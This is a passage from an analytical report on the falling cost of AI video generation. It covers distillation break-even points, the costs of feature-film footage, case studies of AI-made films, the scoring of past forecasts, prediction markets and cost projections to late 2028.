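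### When extra training pays for itself

Extra training is worthwhile if it saves enough compute on each clip and the model makes enough clips:

**clips to break even = extra training compute ÷ compute saved per clip**

One option is to train a smaller model for longer. According to curves fitted by Besnier and colleagues, a model with 643 million parameters needs about 36 million training clips to match the loss of a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on 10 million. If compute is proportional to size, training the smaller model takes twice as much compute, but each pass during generation takes 44% less. At 100 passes per clip, these savings offset the extra training compute after about 700,000 generated clips. With a distilled student that needs only three passes per clip, the break-even point rises to about 23 million. The next smaller model, with 447 million parameters, would never catch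 up because its loss levels off at a higher value.

Open-Sora's developers tried a more heavily compressed autoencoder, which cut the tokens in a five-second clip from 76,000 to 19,000 and made generation more than ten times as fast. But the main network learned slowly from the compressed clips. They ran out of compute before training fully converged, and the fast version made worse videos than the original.

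Distillation makes up for its training compute much sooner. *Adversarial Gradient Forcing for Robust Few-Step Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) compares the training compute of its own method, AGF, with that of three others on H20 chips. *GPD* (2026) reports a run that used even less. For the teacher's speed, the table uses the figure from *MiraBench* (2026) of about 48 seconds per clip for the small Wan2.1 on an A100. It assumes that every student takes a tenth as long, saving 43 seconds per clip, and treats all chip-hours as equal.

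| Distillation run | Chip-hours | Clips to break even |
|---|---|---|
| GPD | 13 | 1,100 |
| AGF | 364 | 30,000 |
| Self Forcing | 432 | 36,000 |
| OPSD-V | 944 | 79,000 |
| LongLive | 2,774 | 231,000 |

Distilling a larger model takes more compute but also saves more on each clip. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) reports that Wan2.2-14B takes about five minutes per clip on an H100. A student that takes a tenth as long would save 3,100 chip-hours, the amount used by the original CausVid run, after about 41,000 clips.

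The lowest figures for training compute may leave out a lot. *GPD* lists CausVid's training at 1.35 chip-days, while CausVid's developers reported about 128. *GPD* probably used a much smaller setup for its comparison.

A model has to generate millions of clips before generation uses as much compute as training the base model did. Factorial Funds estimated that generation would overtake Sora's training compute after 15 to 38 million minutes of video. For Movie Gen, which takes 50 denoising steps with guidance, the higher estimate of training compute would be matched after 2.9 million full-length clips. A distilled student model that needs only three passes per clip would have to make 97 million clips to use as much. As generation takes less compute, training therefore becomes a larger share of the total compute per clip, unless the number of clips grows just as fast.

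## Turning cost trends into capability forecasts

A cost trend can predict when AI video will become capable of something only if cost is the obstacle, which is true for only some uses. Google charges 7 cents a second for 720p video, so footage for a 90-minute film costs $378. A studio with $50 million could buy more than 130,000 takes of every second. Nobody has yet turned such footage into a film that matches a $50 million production, so something other than the price of generation must be preventing it.

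### A procedure for dating a capability

1. Choose a capability and define it, including the length and quality of the video and how much human work the definition allows.
2. State the cost at which it becomes practical, counting discarded takes.
3. Project algorithms and chips separately, each with a range.
4. Ask whether the capability would exist today if generation were free. If not, the projected date is only the earliest possible one.

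If algorithms cut the cost by a factor of a each year and chips by a factor of h, the third step gives:

**years until practical = log(cost now ÷ practical cost) ÷ log(a × h)**

The forecast ranges can come from the earlier sections' separate estimates for algorithms and chips. A fast assumption is 3-fold a year for algorithms, close to the estimates for language models, and 1.5-fold for chips, which is Epoch AI's trend in performance per dollar. Together they cut costs 4.5-fold a year. This counts some of the gain from 4-bit arithmetic twice, which is tolerable at the optimistic end of a range. A slow assumption is 1.5-fold a year for algorithms, the bottom of the range for language models, and 1.1-fold for chips, because unchanged video models gained so little from the latest chip generation. Together these cut costs 1.65-fold a year.

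A video stream generated separately for each viewer and funded by advertising might bring in 20 cents per viewer per hour (an invented figure). At Google's price, an hour of video costs $252, or 1,260 times that revenue. The formula gives 4.7 years for the cost to fall to 20 cents under the fast assumption and 14 years under the slow one. The chip cost of the accelerated Wan2.1-14B is only about ten times the revenue, at about $2 per hour of video for someone who owns a GB300. Starting from that cost shortens the forecasts to 1.5 and 4.6 years, so the starting point affects the result about as much as the growth rate does.

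Cost really is the main obstacle here. For a feature film it isn't, as the next calculation suggests.

### Ninety minutes of footage

A 90-minute film needs 1,122 of Wan's 4.8-second clips. The chip costs below are based on the run times that Wu and colleagues measured on a GB300 and on SemiAnalysis' owner's and retail rates.

| Method | Chip-hours for 90 minutes | Cost with one take | Cost with ten takes |
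|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, list price | unknown | $378 | $3,780 |
| Original Wan2.1-14B | 152 | $352–762 | $3,520–7,620 |
| Accelerated Wan2.1-14B | 1.3 | $3–6 | $30–64 |

On an RTX 5090, the accelerated model would make the same 90 minutes in 3.6 hours, so one consumer card could generate ten takes of every shot in a day and a half. Wan's silent footage would look dated next to the best commercial video of late 2026. But even the highest cost in the table is tiny compared with film budgets.

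Ten takes is an assumption. Two films from 2026 give actual counts.

The July 2026 post *can an llm make a feature length movie on its own* describes an amateur's use of language models to adapt the 1908 novel *The House on the Borderland*. The final cut runs 6,454 seconds and uses 849 of the 6,358 clips generated, or 13%. Each finished second took about eight seconds of generated video. At the 10 cents a second that Google then charged for Gemini Omni Flash, the final cut would cost $645 and all the footage $5,146. These figures are conversions, not the actual bill, because most of the film came from Veo 3.1. The language models that planned and checked the work used about $5,000 of computing at list prices, nearly as much as the video, but subscriptions of $200 a month covered it.

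*Hell Grind*, a 95-minute action fantasy from the video platform Higgsfield, discarded far more. Screen Daily reports that the first 25 minutes took 16,181 generations for 253 finished shots, or about 64 per shot. The company says the film cost under $500,000, and according to Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*, $400,000 of that went to computing.

That comes to $70 for each finished second, a thousand times Google's November price. If the whole film needed 64 attempts per shot, that would explain a factor of 64. The remaining factor of about 16 could come from a more expensive model, a higher resolution, clips much longer than the shots cut from them, or the platform's margin. No Film School's *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film* suggests the budget reflects what the generations cost, or would cost, on Higgsfield's own platform, in which case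 it may be a list price that nobody paid.

Both counts are far above the 1.1 attempts implied by the brokerage estimate for Seedance 2.0 cited earlier. It is much easier to get a usable standalone clip than one that fits the shots on either side of it. For a film, 8 to 64 attempts is a better planning figure, so 90 minutes would cost $3,000 to $24,000 at Google's price.

### If the footage were free

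Free generation probably would not have saved the amateur's film. Its maker calls the film a failure and attributes very little of that to the price of generation.

The instructions asked for a feature, but the first storyboard ran only 49 minutes. The language model kept packing several actions and a line of dialogue into eight-second shots, and wrote 30 seconds of narration for 40 seconds of pictures. Veo confused left and right, gave lines to the wrong character, dropped parts of action scenes and turned the book's swine-like monsters into ordinary pigs. After watching a cut, the maker would give the models about 400 lines of corrections. The models fixed the large groups of problems and then stopped as if the job were done, so the same errors were still there on the third or fifth viewing.

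More attempts helped less than you would expect from the average success rate, because a shot that failed once was much more likely to fail again. This is the uneven-prompts problem from the section on measuring cost. Lower prices make retries cheaper, but some hard shots may never come out right.

Higgsfield ran into a similar limit with professionals in charge. Its chief executive, Alex Mashrabov, told Screen Daily that scenes with several characters feel like "a slot machine", and that some shots took hundreds of attempts to get every character in the right place doing the right thing.

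Someone also has to watch the takes. Watching ten takes of a 90-minute film takes 15 hours and costs $450 at the editor's wage assumed earlier, $30 an hour. Watching 64 takes requires 96 hours and costs $2,880. At Google's current price, generation costs eight times as much as viewing. If generation became ten times cheaper, viewing would be the larger expense, and further cuts in the price of video would make little difference until software could judge the takes reliably. The amateur project used Gemini 3.5 Flash to review its video and had trouble telling good work from bad.

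Adding human direction appears to help more than generating more footage. A reader of the post pointed to a hobbyist who makes 20-minute anime episodes with Seedance 2 and edits them by hand. The reader judged these episodes significantly better, but Seedance 2 is also a better and more expensive model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human direction.

Audience demand also matters. *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, a science-fiction thriller from Bona Film Group, opened in Chinese cinemas on 23 October 2026. AFP's *China's first AI film hits cinemas, but ticket sales lag* (2026) reports that nearly 100 people worked on it for more than two years, at a cost of over 10 million yuan ($1.5 million). The film earned $253,000 in its first 11 days, according to Lang's *China’s First AI Feature Earns Just $253,000 In 11 Days* (2026), and Chinese forecasts put its final gross at less than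 a third of its cost.

Generating the footage probably took a modest part of that budget. Even at Veo 3.1's price of 40 cents a second, $1.5 million would buy about 700 takes of every second of a 90-minute film. Stanley Rosen, a specialist in Chinese cinema quoted in *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026), doubts that audiences would go to a cinema for an AI film unless it matched films like *Avatar* or *Nezha 2*. The flop shows that a cheaply made film can still lose most of what it cost, but it is weak evidence about what audiences will accept, since most films of any kind lose money.

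### Scoring forecasts that have come due

Deepak Mathivanan, the Cantor Fitzgerald analyst who estimated the cost of a Sora clip at $1.30, predicted in November 2025 that running video models would become five times cheaper by 2026 and three times cheaper again in 2027.

Nobody can check the forecast against Sora's costs, because OpenAI never published them before it closed the service. Sora 2's list price did not change between December 2025 and June 2026. Across the market, though, prices at a fixed quality fell roughly two- to eightfold a year, and Google's fell about fivefold. The forecast was therefore about right for prices, though it is uncertain how closely prices track costs. The threefold fall for 2027 looks reasonable because it lies between the slow and fast assumptions above.

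In July 2025, Uzwyshyn forecast the speed of AI video generation in *The Evolution and Future of AI Video*. He measured speed as the length of a clip divided by the time it took to generate, so 1 means real time. Runway's Gen-4 Turbo and OpenAI's Sora both scored 0.33, and Google's Veo 3 scored 0.05. Assuming the best score would double every year, he projected 0.67 for 2026 and 1.33 for 2027. He still argued that real time was plausible by 2026, because a system for animated talking characters had already reached it, and that generating a 90-minute film in an hour was likely by 2027.

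The real-time prediction came true, at least in the laboratory. JetDiffusion makes 4.8 seconds of video in 4.1 seconds on one GB300, a score of 1.17, and the small Wan model scores 4.4 on an RTX 5090. The doubling rule would not have predicted this, and Uzwyshyn's data gave little reason to trust the rule. His scores for the fastest Runway models rise from 0.07 in 2023 to 1.17 in 2024, then fall to 0.33 in 2025 because Runway gave up speed for quality. The scores are also based on waiting times on an unknown number of chips.

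His film prediction is not due until 2027, but current hardware is already fast enough to meet it. One GB300 would take 77 minutes to generate 90 minutes of clips, and two would take 38. The output would be 1,122 unrelated five-second clips, so a speed forecast for "a film" can come true without producing a film.

In February 2024, shortly after OpenAI announced Sora, an online commenter made the bolder prediction that within two years, a team of five to ten people would be able to make the equivalent of a $500 million superhero film in six months for under $1 million.

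By February 2026 this had not happened. Three months later, *Hell Grind* came close in team size, budget and production time, with 15 people, under $500,000 and about two weeks of production after several years of work on the script. Creative Bloq notes that these figures come from the company and that the film screened at a side event during Cannes, not at the festival itself. The film's quality fell well short, so the commenter was nearly right about the cost of making something feature-length but wrong about how it would look. Anyone forecasting from cost trends should expect this pattern.

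Tianwei Yin, who helped develop CausVid, made a narrower prediction in Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?*. He expected systems to generate five minutes of video efficiently by the following year and an hour not long after. The five-minute part has held up well, since APEX and FAST-AR were both making videos several minutes long by late 2026. Generating an hour of video continuously would remove many of the joins between clips, but would not by itself produce a plot.

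### Open forecasts about AI-made films

The best-known forecast is Manifold's *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full*, a market where people bet play money on whether an AI will be able to generate a full high-quality movie from a prompt in early 2028. The blogger Scott Alexander created the market, and its terms require a movie "more or less comparable to a big-budget studio film". A "pretty good" movie counts even if viewers can tell that an AI made it. A private system also qualifies, provided there is confirmation that it exists.

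The terms set no limit on cost. A laboratory could spend $10 million generating one film and still satisfy them, so a fall in the price of video should barely affect the odds. The market's history is consistent with that:

| Date | Chance | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early February 2024 | about 30% | |
| Mid-February 2024 | about 40% | OpenAI announced Sora |
| May 2025 | 38% | |
| April 2026 | 26% | OpenAI was closing Sora |
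| June 2026 | 32% | |

*Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (Alexander, 2024) reported the 2024 jump. The May 2025 figure comes from Manifold, and the newest is from Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, which counts 4,463 traders. Video became several times cheaper to generate between May 2025 and June 2026, while the odds fell slightly.

Traders disagree about which obstacles matter. One, who put the chance at 12 to 15%, wrote that no system could keep a story coherent for even five minutes, and that acting, pacing and character development are different problems from making better clips. The same trader took Sora's closure as a sign that the leading companies were losing interest. Another argued that a collection of models wired together in advance should count, as long as a person needed only 20 seconds of prompting per film, even when making a thousand films. That reading makes a yes much more likely, because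 it allows a language model to write, plan and edit.

Alexander sketched such a system in 2024. A language model would write a plot summary and expand it into a 100-point outline, and Sora would turn each point into a one-minute clip. He thought this required gradual improvement rather than a breakthrough. The *House on the Borderland* project is close to a test of the idea, using 12 models from five companies in 2026. It produced a film of the right length. Its maker expects the remaining problems to be solved by the end of 2027, partly because language models' trouble with timing and forgetfulness affects many other tasks, which gives developers strong reasons to fix it. A commenter on the post expects films that are no longer obviously silly within two years, and says progress has slowed since the leading laboratories stopped competing to have the best video generator.

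FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, answered nearly the same question in mid-2026, with a minimum length of 90 minutes and a deadline of 1 January 2028. It calls a yes "very unlikely" because leading models make clips of 8 to 20 seconds, and existing AI features, including *Hell Grind* and the 75-minute *Dreams of Violets*, depended on thousands of generations and heavy human editing. It cites complaints in reviews about nonsensical plots, jitter and awkward dialogue. It also expects companies to build tools for filmmakers rather than machines that replace them. But it acknowledges that a laboratory could demonstrate an automated pipeline privately, and points to Google's partnership of about $75 million with the film company A24.

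The judgement deserves some weight, since Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. But whether a film is "pretty good" is a less traditional question than who wins an election. The clip-length argument is also weaker than it looks, because most shots in an ordinary film last only a few seconds, and those in *Hell Grind* averaged about six.

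Forecasters on Metaculus, which combines many people's predictions into one distribution, expect AI-made hits to come later. In October 2025, 173 of them gave a median of June 2029 for a wholly AI-generated film reaching the top spot on a popular streaming service, in Metaculus' *When will an original, wholly AI-generated feature film rank #1* (2022). The middle half of the distribution runs from January 2027 to July 2038. For a critically acclaimed film, the median in Metaculus' *When will AI wholly create an original, critically-acclaimed feature film?* (2023) was July 2030 as of March 2025. By November it had moved to January 2031, according to the related questions shown beside Metaculus' *When will the New York Times publish an article* (2024). The median moved six months later over about eight months, so the expected wait shortened by only about two months.

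### How the terms move the odds

Small changes in a forecasting question can affect its probability more than a year of progress does. Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality* requires a film only as good as *The Room*, a famously bad drama from 2003. The film needs a minimally coherent plot and must not be too painful to watch to the end. In September 2024, traders gave this a 68% chance.

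Manifold's *When will the first completely AI-made feature-length movie be released?* sets stricter rules for human involvement than for quality. The prompt can be up to 2,048 characters long, and the makers can test several finished films on audiences. But a film fails if a human stitches scenes together or picks the best next shot, which would rule out both *Hell Grind* and the amateur's film.

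Some published odds are hard to reconcile. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, updated in June 2026, gives a 78% chance that AI will generate a high-quality movie from a script by January 2028, and a 72% chance that AI will write a high-quality movie script from a prompt by then. If AI can do both, the two steps could be combined to make a movie from a prompt. The chance of both must be at least 78 + 72 − 100 = 50%, yet the market on going from prompt to movie stood at 32%. The most likely explanation is that "high-quality" sets a lower bar in the script-to-movie question than in Alexander's. Traders may also have priced the markets without comparing them.

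Only one of these questions depends directly on cost. Manifold's *In 2030, which of the following prompts will an AI be able* requires the AI to be publicly accessible and to cost less than roughly $100 per film. For a 90-minute film in which every shot is generated once, that limit is 1.9 cents per second, about a quarter of what Google charges. If every shot needs ten takes, the limit is 0.19 cents per second, and Google's price would have to fall 38-fold. The formula gives 2.4 years for that fall under the fast assumption, or early 2029, and 7.3 years under the slow one, which is after the deadline. Counting only the cost of chips, ten takes with the accelerated Wan model already cost less than $100.

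### How much further the cost can fall

A model has to make at least one pass, so a cut as large as the one from 100 passes to three can't happen again. On a logarithmic scale, that cut already achieved three quarters of the possible reduction.

Encoding the text and decoding the video also take a growing share of the time. On a GB300, everything outside the main network takes 7% of JetDiffusion's time, up from 0.3% for the original Wan2.1-14B. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090, it takes nearly half.

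| | Wan2.1-14B, GB300 | Wan2.1-1.3B, RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Total time with three passes | 4.11 s | 0.87 s |
| Time outside the main network | 0.28 s | 0.39 s |
| Total with one pass | 1.56 s, 2.6 times as fast | 0.55 s, 1.6 times as fast |
| Total if the main network took no time | 0.28 s, 15 times as fast | 0.39 s, 2.2 times as fast |

Sparse attention has also already delivered much of the speedup it can provide. An attention call in JetDiffusion takes 9.98 milliseconds on the GB300, so the 40 calls in a pass take 0.4 seconds of the 1.28-second total. Removing attention altogether would make each pass only 1.45 times as fast.

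If the model made a single pass and attention took no time, generating the clip would take about 1.2 seconds, 3.5 times as fast as JetDiffusion. Going faster on the same chip would require a smaller network, fewer tokens, fewer bits per number or a faster decoder. None of these has an obvious limit, but each could reduce quality. Commercial services may have much more room to improve, since outsiders don't know how many passes they make. Google's price for a second of video is roughly 60 to 130 times the chip cost of generating a second with accelerated Wan, and part of that gap may be savings that Google has yet to make.

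### Where the savings go

When a method becomes more efficient, users and developers usually ask for longer and sharper clips, and the compute required grows faster than clip length or pixel count. By the FLOP formula, a model with full attention needs about 33 times as many operations for a ten-second 1080p clip at 24 frames per second as for a five-second 720p clip at 16. That is about 17 times as many per second of video, enough to cancel almost two years of progress at the fast rate or more than five at the slow rate.

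They also make more video. Ganglani cites a report by the Chinese magazine *Caixin* that over 95% of the more than 120,000 microdramas (serials in very short episodes for phones) released in China in the first quarter of 2026 were AI-generated, compared with almost none a year earlier. The cost of making one fell to as little as $3,000. If none cost less, the quarter's AI microdramas cost at least $340 million to produce, including writing, editing and other labour.

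For microdramas, cost was probably the main obstacle, or at least the last one. The episodes are short, and viewers watch them on a small screen and evidently tolerate flaws they would not accept in a cinema. A forecaster who applied the four steps to microdramas in early 2025 might have predicted the change. The same steps applied to feature films would have revealed problems with story and continuity.

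Economists call this kind of response a rebound. Total spending is the price per second times the number of seconds, so if the price falls to a fifth and people make ten times as much video, spending doubles. A forecast that clips will get cheaper therefore doesn't imply that generating video will use less electricity or fewer chips overall.

### A projection to late 2028

The table applies the slow and fast assumptions for two years from November 2026. It holds quality, resolution and length fixed, and assumes sellers' margins stay the same.

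| | November 2026 | Slow, November 2028 | Fast, November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost | | 2.7-fold | 20-fold |
| Google's price for a second of 720p video | 7 cents | 2.6 cents | 0.35 cents |
| Lowest price at a similar rating (FLUX 3 Max) | 4.25 cents | 1.6 cents | 0.21 cents |
| 90 minutes at Google's price, one take | $378 | $139 | $19 |
| The same with ten takes | $3,780 | $1,390 | $187 |
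| The same with 64 takes | $24,200 | $8,900 | $1,200 |

Rates near the middle of the evidence, 2.5-fold for algorithms and 1.3-fold for chips, would give a fall of about tenfold.

The fast assumption would be hard to meet for a system that is already efficient, because it requires a ninefold saving from algorithms alone in two years. For JetDiffusion on a GB300, that means cutting 4.11 seconds to 0.46. Even a single pass in which attention took no time would not be enough. If the rest of the pass scales with the size of the network, reaching the target would also require a 5-billion-parameter network instead of the 14-billion one and half as many tokens, with the same decoder and no loss of quality. Prices could still fall 20-fold without these gains if commercial services are far behind laboratory systems and catch up.

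The projections differ enough to test before 2028. The slow one is wrong if, by the end of 2027, a model rated at least as highly as Gemini Omni Flash sells 720p video with sound for under 1.6 cents a second, the price it predicts for the end of 2028. The fast one is very doubtful if the cheapest such model still costs more than 2 cents a second at the end of 2027, since the price would then have to fall more than ninefold in 2028 to match its forecast.

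A price war could produce the first result without technical progress, so a test on a fixed chip is also needed. Under the slow assumption, the best system in November 2028 will take 1.8 seconds to make JetDiffusion's clip on a GB300, at a quality that viewers in a blind vote like as much as JetDiffusion's. Reaching 1.8 seconds a year early would refute the slow rate for algorithms. If the best time is still above 2 seconds at the end of 2027, the fast rate for algorithms is probably wrong.

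The fast assumption for chips is that the cost of running an unchanged method falls by a third each year, and the slow assumption is that it falls by 9%. Another year of rising chip rental prices, like those of November 2026, would be evidence against both.
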